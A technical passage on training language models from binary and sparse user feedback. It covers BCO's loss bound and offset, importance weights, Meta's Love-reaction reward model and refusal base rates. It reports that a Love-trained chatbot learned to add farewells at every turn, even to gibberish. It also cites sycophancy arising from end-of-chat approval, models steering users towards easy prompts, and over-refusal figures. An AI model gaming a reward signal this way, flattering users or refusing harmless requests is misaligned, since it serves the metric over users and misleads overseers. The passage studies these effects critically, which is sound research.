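Jung and colleagues justify this by proving that the loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same data, so pushing it down also pushes down a ceiling on the DPO loss. The proof takes a few lines. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

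$$\frac{1}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)} = (1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > \frac{1}{\sigma(a+b)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(b) > -\log\sigma(a+b)$. Let $a = r_c-\delta$ for the chosen response and $b = \delta-r_r$ for the rejected one. The left side becomes the BCO loss on the pair. On the right, the offset $\delta$ cancels, leaving $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, the DPO loss.

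The bound holds for any offset, but some offsets make it much tighter. The surplus terms are $e^{-(r_c-\delta)}$ and $e^{r_r-\delta}$. Their product doesn't depend on $\delta$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. With rewards of −1 and −3, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO loss is 1.36 with no offset and 0.63 with an offset of −2. Since binary data has no pairs, Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average reward of approved responses and that of rejected ones, smoothed with a moving average during training.

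Implicit rewards are usually negative. Averaged over responses that the starting model would write, the implicit reward equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it falls as the policy learns. Jung and colleagues therefore criticize KTO for replacing a negative reference point with zero, which holds the policy too close to where it started.

BCO also keeps learning from approved responses that have become very unlikely. For the approved response whose log-probability had fallen by 200, KTO's push had almost vanished, but BCO's push with an offset of zero is over 99% of its maximum. The drawback is that a mislabeled approval gets the same push.

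### Why the offset has to carry the base rate

An ordinary classifier can easily add the constant for a new base rate to all its log-odds, but a policy can't, because its probabilities for each prompt must add up to one. In terms of the implicit reward,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward would multiply this sum by $e^{c/\beta}$. The rewards therefore cannot all shift by a constant, so any such shift has to be included in the offset.

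In a dataset with 10% approvals, a response with no evidence either way should have log-odds of $\log(1/9)$, or −2.20. An offset 2.20 higher than in balanced data produces this without changing the policy. If the offset stays at zero and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy can only produce those log-odds by making the response $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) times less likely. It can't do this to every response at once, but it can do it to the responses in the dataset, which shifts their probability to responses that nobody has judged.

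BCO's midpoint doesn't rise when approvals become scarce, because it depends on the average rewards of approvals and complaints, not on their counts. This isn't a problem with the loss as Jung and colleagues write it, which averages approvals and complaints separately and adds the averages. With that loss, 100 approvals carry the same total weight as 900 complaints, so the effective base rate is one half. If the code averages over all examples together, the effective base rate is 10% again, and the midpoint doesn't correct for it.

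Using the average reward of all examples as the offset would be even worse, because the offset would move the wrong way. Suppose approved responses have an average reward of 1 and rejected ones −1. The midpoint is 0, but with 10% approvals the pooled average is −0.8, when the offset should have gone up. For responses at those averages, the push on each approval falls from 0.27 to 0.14 of its maximum, and the push on each complaint rises from 0.27 to 0.45. An older version of Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documentation, which covers a common open-source implementation, describes the offset as the moving average of all implicit rewards, which seems to mean the pooled version.

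The drift that Ma and colleagues criticize in BCO also depends on how the code computes the offset. They describe the offset as a joint average within each batch, but their formula averages approvals and complaints separately, which causes no such drift when both averages are accurate.

### Weighting complaints by task

A single offset can absorb only one constant, so it can't account for both 1.39 for writing and −1.39 for coding. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the classifier could fit those numbers only if every writing answer became about a million times likelier, which is impossible, and every coding answer became about a million times less likely, which would damage the policy.

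The bound on the DPO loss breaks at the same point. It assumes that the chosen and rejected responses answer the same prompt, while here approvals come mostly from writing and complaints mostly from coding. Jung and colleagues repair it with an importance weight on the complaints, a technique they call underlying distribution matching. To make an average over the prompts of complaints equal an average over the prompts of approvals, each complaint needs the weight

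$$m(x) = \frac{P(x\mid v=1)}{P(x\mid v=0)}$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for writing and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for coding. The 100 writing complaints then count as 400 and the 400 coding complaints as 100, which matches the proportions among the approvals. The weight also removes the task term from the ideal log-odds, leaving only the part that compares answers.

Nobody knows these densities for real prompts. Jung and colleagues therefore convert each prompt into a list of numbers with a small text-embedding model and train a logistic regression to predict whether the prompt came with an approval or a complaint. Bayes' rule turns its prediction into the weight:

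$$m(x) = \frac{P(v=1\mid x)}{P(v=0\mid x)} \times \frac{P(v=0)}{P(v=1)}$$

The 2024 version of the paper assumes that $P(v=1)$ and $P(v=0)$ are both one half, so the second factor is 1 and the weight is the classifier's odds.

Suppose that users become much more likely to complain than to praise, and the data contain 100 approvals and 900 complaints, with each verdict split between the tasks as before. This is label shift, so the correct weights are still 4 and 0.25. The approvals are 80 on writing and 20 on coding, and the complaints are 180 on writing and 720 on coding. A classifier trained on all of these data gives odds of 80/180 = 0.44 for writing and 20/720 = 0.028 for coding. Both are too small by the omitted factor, 0.9/0.1 = 9.

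The omission scales both weights equally, so the weighted complaints are still 80% about writing and the task mix still matches. But their total weight falls from 900 to 100. If the loss averages approvals and complaints separately, complaints now count a ninth as much as they should. If it averages over all examples together, the omission happens to help, because it gives the 100 approvals and 900 complaints the same total weight.

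With 90% approvals, the error reverses. The odds are nine times too large, and in a loss with separate averages the complaints get nine times too much weight. This case is more worrying because a good model may well collect mostly approvals, and because the KTO experiments suggest that an excess of rejections does more damage than an excess of approvals. In either case, a developer can easily fix the error by training the logistic regression on equal numbers of approvals and complaints, or by multiplying its odds by the ratio of complaints to approvals.

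Hugging Face still offers the weighting in 2026 as an option for data in which the prompts behind approvals and complaints differ a lot. By default its classifier uses 1,024 prompts, and the code limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10. The documentation doesn't specify whether the classifier sees equal numbers of approvals and complaints, which matters more because of these limits. With the uncorrected odds of 0.44 and 0.028, both weights would rise to 0.5, so every complaint would count the same and the weighting would no longer correct for task. Even with correct weights, the lower limit raises the weight for coding from 0.25 to 0.5, so writing makes up 67% of the weighted complaints instead of 80%. For skewed feedback, it's worth checking the code before relying on this option.

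Even a perfect weight discounts complaints most heavily on the tasks where the model does worst. If a task has no approvals, its complaints get a weight of zero, and BCO learns nothing from them directly. The reasoning behind the bound supports this, because there is no better answer to compare them with, but a developer who collects complaints about bad coding answers in the hope of fixing them may be disappointed.

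### What the weights achieved in experiments

Jung and colleagues first varied the share of prompts that had both an approved and a rejected response. They used two groups of prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored responses. One group came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, and the other from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. They compared the trained models with Llama-2-7b-chat on 300 prompts per task. When only 25% of the FLAN prompts had both kinds of response, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, while weighted BCO did better.

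The ShareGPT result is harder to explain. The weights helped most there when a larger share of prompts had both verdicts, although more overlap should leave less mismatch to correct. So the experiment supports the claim that weighting helps, but gives less support to the explanation of why.

A second set of experiments imitated feedback from a deployed model. Jung and colleagues built each training dataset from one model's responses in UltraFeedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. They did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses received about as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down on three groups of conversational prompts and instructions, but a much smaller share of thumbs-up on FLAN and question answering. Weighted BCO beat unweighted BCO on all three datasets with both base models. KTO did not improve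 the smaller base model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on either Llama dataset.

Some tasks in the GPT-3.5 Turbo data were balanced and the others leaned towards thumbs-down, so thumbs-up must have been a minority overall. The assumption of equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down therefore fails in the paper's own simulation, unless the classifier was given a balanced sample.

The paper also tested the parts of BCO separately on StableLM, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses as the opponent:

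| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss alone | 12.18 |
| With the offset | 13.75 |
| With the weights | 14.84 |
| With both, weights from one classifier | 14.60 |
| With both, weights from eight classifiers | 16.16 |

The paper's text gives 21.59% and 25.09% for the last two rows, but the table is more credible because 16.16% also appears as the full method's result in a separate comparison.

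The offset alone adds 1.57 points and the weights alone add 2.66. Together they add 3.98, slightly less than the sum of 4.23, which doesn't support Jung and colleagues' claim that the two do little individually but greatly improve the result together. The quality of the weights seems to matter as much as having them. When the offset is already in place, weights from one classifier add less than a point, and replacing it with an ensemble of eight, each trained on a different split of the data, adds another 1.56. These differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. If there were 1,000 test prompts, for example, each win rate would have a standard error of about one point.

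Jung and colleagues also tried weighting examples by the entropy of the predicted verdict, which is highest for prompts equally likely to get either one. This beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. In the writing and coding example, entropy weighting would treat both tasks equally, because an 80% and a 20% chance of approval have the same entropy. In the UltraFeedback simulation, where some tasks are balanced and the rest draw mostly complaints, it gives less weight to much the same prompts as the density ratio does. Its success there suggests roughly down-weighting prompts with predictable verdicts may provide much of the benefit.

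### The 2025 version and a successor

The version of BCO that Jung and colleagues (2025) published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics keeps the bound and the offset but omits the weighting from the loss. Its experiments also address a different question. On two datasets of preference pairs, BCO performed about as well as DPO. On HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate the helpfulness of individual responses, it beat DPO with all four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, while KTO beat DPO only with the small ones.

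For HelpSteer2, Jung and colleagues counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and 3 or below as a thumbs-down, and used only prompts that were also in DPO's training pairs. Each prompt therefore came with two responses of different quality. This makes the comparison with DPO fair, but it removes much of the link between task and rating that real feedback buttons produce. The newer results are better evidence for BCO as a general training method, but the 2024 experiments are still the relevant ones for feedback from different tasks.

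Ma and colleagues extended BCO in 2026 to a setting where the labels are even more entangled. To adapt a model to one user, they treat that user's own texts as approvals and other people's texts as complaints. Many of the "complaints" are then perfectly good, and pushing them down would also push down ordinary competence at the task. Ma and colleagues assume that a share $\alpha$ of the other users' material matches the target user's preferences, and subtract its expected contribution:

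$$\text{corrected complaint loss} = \frac{L_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,L_{\text{own}}}{1-\alpha}$$

Both $L$ terms are average losses from treating texts as rejected, the first for other users' texts and the second for the user's own. If these losses are 0.8 and 1.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the corrected loss is 0.4. The method replaces a negative corrected loss with zero, because a flexible model could otherwise lower its loss without limit. On five personalized writing tasks, the method consistently outperformed the alternatives, including KTO and BCO.

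Here $\alpha$ is a base rate that the developer must estimate, and an estimate made for one user may be wrong for another. For someone with unusual tastes, an $\alpha$ estimated from typical users would be too high, so the method would subtract too much of the signal that distinguishes that person.

### Which mix of tasks the weights should match

BCO weights complaints so that their mix of tasks resembles that of the approvals, but this mix may differ from that of the requests the model will get. In the dataset with 100 approvals and 900 complaints, 74% of all verdicts concern coding, but after weighting, BCO trains as if only 20% of requests did. Since this is covariate shift, a policy with unlimited data and capacity would still learn the right answers for both tasks. A real policy has to compromise between the tasks, and the weighting would make it favor writing.

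Jung and colleagues also tested the opposite, weighting the approvals to resemble the complaints, which would favor coding in this example. This gave the best results of all their variants on the data from Llama-2-7b-chat but did worse than no weighting on the data from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither direction is right in general.

If the developer knows the deployment mix $t(x)$, the same derivation gives a weight for each verdict that matches it:

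$$m_v(x) = \frac{t(x)}{P(x\mid v)}$$

For an even split between writing and coding, writing approvals and coding complaints get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and coding approvals and writing complaints get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, each task supplies half of the approvals and half of the complaints, so the verdict no longer indicates the task, and the training mix matches the mix in use. Jung and colleagues did not include this variant in their comparison of weighting schemes. The variant requires an estimate of $t(x)$, which a developer can get by counting requests, without any verdicts. If the mix is likely to keep changing, a developer can instead train for the worst plausible mix.

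## Meta's Love reactions: a signal given to one message in a thousand

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages and attach a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these reactions and then trained a chatbot to get more of them. In the reward model's training data, 10% of messages had a reaction, about a hundred times the base rate in use. Unlike the experiments with KTO and BCO, this work includes results from live users.

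### Choosing and modelling the signal

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to collect in bulk, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested how well three kinds of feedback predicted whether a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

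Ten percentage points is a large increase for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives, though for someone who got ten messages on the first day it amounts to a single heart. The analysis controls for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images. But people who give hearts may have liked the chatbot more to begin with, in which case a model that gets more hearts might not keep more users.

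The reward model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and outputs the probability of a Love reaction. A random sample of a million messages would have contained only about 1,000 reactions, so Han and colleagues upsampled them to 100,000. Online advertisers have the same problem with clicks and usually solve it by discarding examples without a click. The advertising data in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) had about one click for every 80 non-clicks, and the first step was to drop 80% of the non-clicks.

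Hearts are binary feedback on single responses, while training a policy requires comparing responses to the same prompt. To measure how much accuracy is lost without direct comparisons, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of preference pairs and kept only one response from each pair, labelled by whether it had won. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. But winners made up half of that dataset, so although the experiment supports training on single-response labels, it didn't test positive labels as rare as hearts.

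### What upsampling does to the scores

Correcting the scores for the real base rate takes one number, the ratio of the prior odds in use to those in training:

$$\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9} \approx 0.009$$

Multiplying a score's odds by this factor gives the chance of a reaction in use:

| Reward model's score | Chance of a Love reaction in use |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
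| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

Label shift is often a doubtful assumption, but upsampling satisfies it by construction, as long as the developer picks messages at random within each label. The developer needs to calculate the factor only once. A corrected score estimates how likely users are to react to a particular response. If a new model writes more of the responses that users love, its average corrected score rises, but the factor stays at 0.009.

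The correction doesn't change the order of individual scores, so it matters little for how Han and colleagues train the policy, which writes four responses to each prompt and learns from the one with the highest score. It also leaves the area under the curve unchanged, which is partly why they chose to report that measure (0.85). Their test set of 5,000 conversations would include only a handful of reactions at the natural rate, so they presumably enriched it too.

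Correcting the scores can change which model has the higher average. In a hypothetical example, every response from one model scores 0.5, while half of a second model's responses score 0.9 and the other half score 0.05. The first model has the higher raw average, 0.5 to 0.475, but after correction, users would love 0.9% of its responses and 3.8% of the second model's. The order changes because the raw scale understates the differences between high-scoring responses. A response with a score of 0.99 counts about twice as much as one with 0.5 in the raw average, and about 53 times as much in the corrected one.

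Ragesh and Singh (2026) make the general point in *Lost in the Funnel* that good ranking in advertising systems does not guarantee scores reliable enough for setting bids or quality thresholds. The usual tests can miss the problem because they use the same skewed data as training. Clicks are also far more common in the public dataset *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025) than in real traffic. The remedy provided with the dataset is to give each non-click extra weight when measuring the loss. With Meta's proportions, each message without a reaction would count 111 times.

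To forecast how users will receive a new chatbot, Han and colleagues average its scores on 10,000 fixed prompts. They recommend this as a check before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety. They report no correction for upsampling. The averages they publish for three later models are between 0.022 and 0.029, more than twenty times the real reaction rate, so the scores are almost certainly uncorrected.

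The forecasts still worked well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimized for hearts, the mean score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among live users. With only ten versions, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. One likely reason is that the correction is nearly linear at low scores. Doubling a score from 0.02 to 0.04 roughly doubles the corrected chance, from 0.018% to 0.038%. If the versions differed mainly in how they spread responses over the low end of the scale, raw and corrected averages would rank them in the same order. The raw average is more likely to mislead for a model that occasionally writes a response with a very high score, and training a model to maximize the score could produce such responses.

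### Three objectives and a live test

Han and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three objectives at once, each with its own reward model and its own prompts. The helpfulness reward model learned from annotators' preference pairs. The safety reward model penalized harmful responses to adversarial prompts, and the Love reward model scored responses to prompts from real users. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions of the model, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

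| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Love reactions from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts per million prompts (0.1%), the moderate model 1,100 and the aggressive model 1,280. The 95% interval for the relative gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate model and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to a model. If a few users give many of the hearts, the real uncertainty is larger, and the aggressive model's gain is much more likely to be distinguishable from zero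 than the moderate model's, which might not be.

The raw Love scores predicted gains of 18% and 33%. Both are higher than the measured gains but inside the intervals, so the test is not evidence that the uncorrected averages failed, even for models optimized against the score.

The losses in helpfulness are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues describe them as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because the scores of a reward model trained on pairs have no meaningful zero. The absolute differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. If the scores are still on the Bradley-Terry scale, a response with the baseline's average score would beat one with the moderate model's average about 52% of the time. It would beat one with the aggressive model's average about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not severe loss.

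The aggressive model also learned to say goodbye, in some conversations at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both Love-trained models ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question as the baseline did. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the reward model had learned a real correlation, which the policy exploited. But the word itself can't have accounted for many of the new hearts. If farewells still get hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total, out of a gain of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone or from endings without the word.

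Han and colleagues count reactions per prompt, so a model can also raise its measured rate by ending conversations sooner, even if it gets no more hearts. Suppose a user would have sent ten prompts and put a heart on the last response. If the model ends the conversation after eight prompts and still gets a heart, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related weakness of live tests, in which a model improves its results by steering users towards prompts that it handles well. Counting reactions per user or per conversation would be a useful check on the 28% figure.

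For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is also high, since a helpfulness reward model should score a farewell high at the end of a chat and low in the middle. Another option is to predict more than one kind of behaviour. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a mental health chatbot to predict 39 signals, including complaints, insights and whether the user comes back. In tests with simulated users, choosing responses only for their effect on returning barely worked, because the forecasts hardly differed between candidate responses. Choosing only for user agreement achieved 95% of the improvement in predicted retention that came from their chosen mix of signals. But optimizing for signals of this kind also made users write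 shorter messages and disclose less, which a developer looking only at retention would have missed. In a live test, a model trained on the mix did improve retention.

### Tasks, farewells and refusals

Han and colleagues found Love reactions mostly in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Users often gave them as a warm way to end a conversation. The live gains were largest in similar areas, namely role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

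*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same patterns in a later Meta project, which covered 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user signals, including Love reactions, and decided that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. One reason was that the ratio of positive to negative feedback differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict the label by recognizing the task. BCO's importance weights address the same shortcut. Another reason was that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to the sycophancy OpenAI reported in ChatGPT. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save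 it for the final answer, which taught the model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

Some of these biases do more damage than others. The task shortcut largely cancels in best-of-four selection, because all four responses answer the same prompt. But a farewell is part of the response, and the policy can add one for any prompt, which fits the behaviour Meta saw.

Nie and colleagues used only two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and only to help rank candidate responses for supervised training. The main reward came from annotators' preferences, but it was also over-optimized. The reward model scored one version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, yet the depth of live users' engagement fell by 2.9%. A high correlation over past versions is therefore weak protection once training optimizes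 the score heavily.

Love reactions also depend on whether the response is a refusal. A user who asks for something harmful and is refused rarely sends a heart, so the refusal is labeled 0 in the training data, the same as a bad answer. Han and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. They tried filtering such examples out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward. This mostly worked, with safety violations rising by about 1.4 percentage points at the lower Love weight and no further at the higher one.

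Users' written praise has a similar bias. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of conversations and found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for answering inappropriate requests. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group they sampled, and were about as common among praised responses as among criticized ones. So the bias affects the small part of the data that a safety team cares about most.

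### What silence means

A label of 0 in Meta's data means only that nobody sent a heart. The user may have disliked the response, liked it without reacting, or not known that reactions exist. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two things that have to happen before a positive signal appears:

$$P(\text{reaction}) = \ell \times t$$

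Here $\ell$ is the chance that the user likes the response, and $t$ is the chance that a user who likes it reacts. Suppose that 90% of users like a coding answer and one in 10,000 of those sends a heart, while 60% like a friendly farewell and one in 200 of those sends a heart. The farewell then gets 33 times as many hearts per message, although fewer users like it. Correcting for upsampling doesn't help, because the corrected score accurately estimates the chance that a user sends a heart, not the chance that they like the response.

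The same model shows how little silence tells a developer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a user liked a response and stayed silent is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\ell\,(1-t)}{1-\ell t}$$

If 80% of users like a response and half of those react, the chance that a user who didn't react liked it is 67%. If only one in a thousand of those who like it reacts, the chance is 79.98%, almost the same as before. The lack of a reaction to a message in Meta's data therefore reveals almost nothing about whether its reader was satisfied. Large numbers of unreacted messages still help the reward model learn which messages attract hearts, but this is narrower than learning which ones satisfy readers.

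Wang and colleagues estimate $\ell$ and $t$ with two separate networks and treat each silent message as a weighted mixture of liked and disliked cases. In simulations on three public datasets, this method predicted the true labels much better than counting silence as dislike. On UltraFeedback, its predictions explained 52% of the variance in the labels, compared with 15% for the simpler method. The gap was widest when only 10% of satisfied users reacted. That was the lowest rate tested, but it is still far above the rate that Love reactions suggest.

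Some of that gap comes from the scale of the scores rather than their order, because a model that counts silence as dislike will underestimate satisfaction everywhere even if it ranks responses perfectly. A more basic problem is that the data determine only the product of $\ell$ and $t$. If 90% of users like a response and 10% of those react, the reaction rate is 9%, the same as if 10% like it and 90% of those react. The method's guarantee assumes that the estimated mixture is already correct, which can't be established from the reactions alone.

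Adding a negative button only partly helps, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may respond at different rates. Suppose 1,000 conversations yield 20 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Those counts could come from 500 good conversations, if 4% of users responded in either case, or from 800 good conversations, if 2.5% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users responded. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with data in which 62.5% of responses were good and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. Averaging the feedback gave an estimate of 26% good responses. Reweighting by topic raised the estimate only to 36%, because dissatisfied users were also over-represented within each topic.

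Morandi and Viswanathan's best method reached 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It assumes roughly how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. When both groups responded equally often in the simulation, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points and the plain average by only 2.5. Operators can't read the two assumed figures off a feedback dashboard, although Morandi and Viswanathan say they can. A dashboard shows only counts, and the example above shows that the same counts fit very different response rates. Operators would need another source, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

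Studies of real users suggest that the way people can give feedback affects how much they give and whether it is positive or negative. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. An automatic classifier found sentiment about the previous answer in about 8% of turns, and it was negative seven times as often as positive. The 8% is probably an undercount, because human readers disagreed with about a quarter of the "neutral" labels they checked. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 public conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Most of it was negative, often a rephrased request or a correction, and praise was rare.

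A chatbot could therefore have a 100% approval rate if measured by hearts, which have no negative counterpart, and about 12% if measured by the comments in its users' messages. If Meta replaced the long press with a visible heart button, users would react more often, and a developer would have to update the correction even though the responses hadn't changed. If the button mainly attracted people who had never reacted before, the ranking of responses could also change.

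Some people also give no feedback because they don't know whether the answer was good. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular users of conversational assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters especially when Love reactions are used to measure quality, because someone who can't check a medical or legal answer can still tell whether it was kind. In a second study with 20 people, users gave more frequent and better feedback with an interface designed to address these barriers than with standard ChatGPT, so low feedback rates are partly due to interface design.

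Written feedback can be worth more than a larger number of clicks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good responses and asked models to revise them. A small model fixed 43% of the errors unaided and 78% with simulated user feedback, while a large one went from 86% to 96%. Complaints from real conversations produced similar gains, though in that test the automatic check of whether a revision had worked agreed only weakly with human judgement. Only a minority of users wrote such complaints, and a filter judged that only 48% of the complaints applied to other users asking the same question. Developers can use a complaint that does apply to improve an answer even if few people send it, but they need to know who stayed silent and why before a count of hearts is useful to them.

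## Refusals when harmful requests are rarer in use than in training

Developers teach a model when to refuse by training it on many harmful requests. Once the model is in use, most people ask it for recipes, code or help with an email. Because harmful requests are rarer in use, a smaller share of the model's refusals is justified, even if it responds to each kind of request as it did in training. The model may also refuse too readily because harmful requests were so common in its training data.

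### The same model, a different mix

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks more than 95% of unsafe prompts on benchmarks, so the first figure is realistic there. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, the model makes 4,750 justified refusals and 250 false ones, so 95% of its refusals are justified. If only 100 of 10,000 real requests are harmful, it makes 95 justified refusals and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its refusals are justified.

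For any harmful share $h$, the odds that a refused request was harmful are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{h}{1-h}$$

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The odds that a refused request is harmful are the ratio of these rates, 19, multiplied by the odds that any given request is harmful. The ratio depends on the model, and the odds it multiplies depend on the traffic. When 5% of requests are harmful, half of all refusals are false. Users with harmless requests are no worse off than when harmful requests were more common, since their chance of being refused is still 5%. The change matters to anyone who treats refusals as evidence about users, for example to suspend accounts or to collect harmful prompts for further training.

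If 1% of requests are harmful, the model can refuse only about 0.05% of harmless requests for 95% of its refusals to be justified. *Llama 2* (2023) reports roughly that rate for Meta's chat model on ordinary prompts, but a much higher rate on 210 borderline prompts, which look dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The overall rate therefore depends on how common borderline requests are. If they make up 1% of harmless traffic, and the model refuses 30% of them and 0.05% of the rest, it refuses 0.35% of harmless requests, and 73% of its refusals are justified. If the 30% rate from the borderline test applied to all harmless requests, only 3% of refusals would be justified.

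### How common harmful requests are

In published logs, a few percent of real messages appear to be harmful, but the figure depends heavily on the definition of harm. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic and the classifier Detoxify flagged 8.12%. Both flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.4%. If the true share is between 3.73% and 10.4%, between 42% and 69% of the example model's refusals would be justified. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), another large collection, the moderation tool flagged at least one message in 5% of conversations. The share of individual messages that are harmful could be lower, because one flagged message is enough to count a conversation, or higher, because the tool may miss many harmful messages.

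A developer's own rules can change the share of messages counted as harmful even more. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages that the moderation tool flagged in WildChat, so a developer that allowed it would count only about 0.7% of messages as harmful. The difference is larger in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, a 2026 study in which three moderation models flagged 1%, 2% and 28% of the material in the same therapy dialogues. About 90% of the flags from the third model, Llama Guard 3, were for specialized advice, which therapists give routinely.

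Toxicity is also a poor measure of harmful intent, since people can ask how to make poison politely or swear while asking about a printer. Scores also vary by platform. In *ShareChat* (2025), conversations that users chose to share had an average toxicity score more than four times as high for Claude as for Perplexity, but shared conversations may not be representative of either service's traffic.

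The kinds of harm also differ between training and use. Of the safety-related prompts that OpenAI used for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), 67% concerned illicit activity. Some of the contrast with WildChat comes from different categories and tools, but it still makes label shift doubtful. If the harmful requests in use differ in kind from those in training, the model may not refuse 95% of them.

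### How the training mix becomes a tendency to refuse

The share of harmful requests in training affects which requests a model refuses if it relies partly on surface cues, but would not if it understood every request perfectly. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 40% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 training requests are harmful, the word appears in 400 harmful requests and 90 harmless ones, so a model that went by this word alone would learn that requests containing it are harmful 82% of the time. If only 100 of 10,000 requests in use are harmful, the word appears in 40 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones, so the correct figure is 29%.

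Adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but very slowly if they are ordinary requests. Adding 400 harmless requests that contain the word "kill", such as how to kill a Python process, would lower the 82% to 45%. Getting the same reduction with ordinary requests would take 40,000 of them.

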